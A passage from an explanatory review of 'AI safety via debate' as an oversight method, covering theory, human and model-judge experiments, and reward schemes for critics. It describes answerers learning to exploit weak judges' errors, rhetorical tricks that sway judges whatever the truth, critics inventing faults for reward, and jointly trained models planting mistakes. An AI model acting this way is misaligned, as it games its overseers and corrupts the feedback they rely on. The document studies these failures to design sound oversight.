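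The proof also requires that the prover can answer every subquestion in its honest argument. Under these conditions, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Training would depend on detecting rewards this small, which is difficult for the same reason that detecting rare penalties is. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must split its argument into very few subclaims per round.

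An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The result gives developers a rule to test, but it is a proof about idealised answerers, not an experiment with trained ones.

### Whether the question has to divide into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to dividing a task into subtasks, because a debate also narrows down to a claim that someone can easily verify. Researchers disagree about whether debate works only for questions that can be divided this way.

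Some argue that debate doesn't need such questions, because the judge never has to build the answer from parts. Suppose a judge approves any delivery route described as "democratic" without checking its length. A rival only has to explain the trick. On this view, debate works if every misleading argument has a rebuttal that answerers can find and the judge will accept.

Others reply that this assumption already breaks the question into a tree of subquestions, because the judge can ask for the best rebuttal to an argument, then for the best rebuttal to that rebuttal, until none remains. Conversely, if a true answer rests on a finite tree of steps that the judge can check, an honest answerer that speaks first can always win by showing the steps that support whichever step its rival disputes.

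This reply assumes that the rebuttals end. A clever enough opponent may also find a persuasive objection to a true argument, and whoever speaks last then wins. Under ordinary scoring, an answerer that is about to lose has no reason to concede, because another lie might work. One proposed rule takes two points from an answerer whose statement is refuted and gives one to its rival. A lie that wins a point and is then refuted leaves the answerer one point down, so it does better by conceding.

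But the rule can also discourage an honest answerer from refuting lies. Refuting a lie earns one point, but the answerer loses two if its rival finds a convincing false reply. If the chance of that is p, the average gain is 1 − 2p, which is positive only when p is below 50%. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on rebuttals can identify the true ones. Debate would then depend on true rebuttals being easier to find during training.

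The disagreement matters little for the bridge question, which one quotation settles, but more for the particle accelerator, whose physics may have no short proof that a person can follow. The accelerator design might still have a flaw that a person could understand once someone pointed it out. But if no objection succeeded, that would be only weak evidence that the design was right.

### Experiments in which the judge lacks a text

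Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Debate made judges more accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in the human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Debate rewards a rival for preventing this.

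Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters. According to the summary of their results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues report that in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

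Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because half the consultants argue for a falsehood and nobody contradicts them. Recchia and colleagues describe a harder comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two sides never reply to each other. If debate did no better than double consultancy, its benefit would come from reading both cases, not from the rivals' attacks.

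The hidden text doesn't guarantee a good verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested judges who hadn't read the detective story under debate. One model accused the real culprit and another an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the story's facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument to exploit a known weakness in human judgment by repeating early information, adding length, using jargon or including a logical fallacy.

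The researchers paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes and another 50 cents for naming the culprit. A judge who raised their chance of being right from 50% to 60% would earn five cents more on average, which is little reason to read carefully. After excluding 31 people who failed a check or read too fast, they had 369 verdicts.

Rewriting an argument moved verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This happened whether the rewritten side was right or wrong. No single technique had a clear effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way, so the average rhetorical trick may work less well. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

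Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap may reflect how difficult the stories were. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. A developer could try asking judges to look for such evidence, although the better judges may simply have noticed it without help.

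The study shows that good presentation is still rewarded even when an opponent can reply. It had no consultancy group, so it doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives.

### Experiments in which the judge lacks skill or knowledge

A judge who has the same material as the debaters may still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues cite later work by Elasky and colleagues (2026), in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers.

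People have done better in some experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Nearly two points of the final ten-point gap existed at the start. With consultancy, accuracy fell most among people with mainstream beliefs whose consultant disagreed with them, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

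Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, recruited through Prolific, on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one assigned a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a text that the participants didn't have. Each participant chose between the two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

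| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in all three debate rows are statistically significant. But the single judges began below 50%, and simply rising to chance would account for more than half of their improvement. Their final percentage corresponds to 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which isn't clearly better than chance. Voting looks more promising, although the researchers obtained both voting rows by combining verdicts they had already collected. Letting people discuss the debate before a final verdict brought no further gain.

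Model judges gave mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that tests debate on people and then substitutes a cheap model as the judge can't assume debate will help the model too.

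All these experiments assigned one side the false answer, so they test whether a judge can tell a true case from a false one, not whether the reward would lead trained answerers to stop defending false answers.

### Rewarding a critic

A full debate takes several turns from two answerers. A version that takes less work has one model answer and another point out faults without writing a rival answer. The critic earns a reward for each fault that the judge confirms.

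*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a related game. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human judge. The trained model was about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the judge scored answers alone, the answerer quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued before the judge, the judge's performance held up throughout training, and the answerer reached a higher peak accuracy. The answerer exploited an even weaker judge faster, but an extra round of debate could make up for the judge's weakness.

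This is better evidence about incentives than the experiments with assigned sides, because the verdicts trained the models. But the judge was a model, and the researchers could measure accuracy against known labels. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training by debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but success in every game declined as the stronger side improved.

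Paying for confirmed faults gives the critic a reason to invent faults. Suppose the critic earns $1 per confirmed fault, and the judge confirms 80% of real faults and 30% of invented ones. If an answer has no faults, an honest critic earns nothing, while one that invents ten earns $3 on average. The answerer would lose reward even though its answer was correct, and might learn to write only claims that nobody could object to.

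A fine for rejected objections can fix the problem in this example. If the fine is L dollars, the critic earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × L dollars for an invented fault and 0.8 − 0.2 × L dollars for a real one. Any fine between about 43 cents and $4 therefore makes real faults profitable to report and invented ones unprofitable. But if a real fault is so subtle that the judge confirms it only 25% of the time, the critic earns less for reporting it than for inventing one, whatever the fine, and does best to ignore it.

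Letting the answerer reply could help expose false objections, but it brings back the drawbacks of a longer debate. The answerer should also lose whatever the critic gains. If one company instead trained both models on their combined reward, the answerer could plant obvious mistakes for the critic to find.
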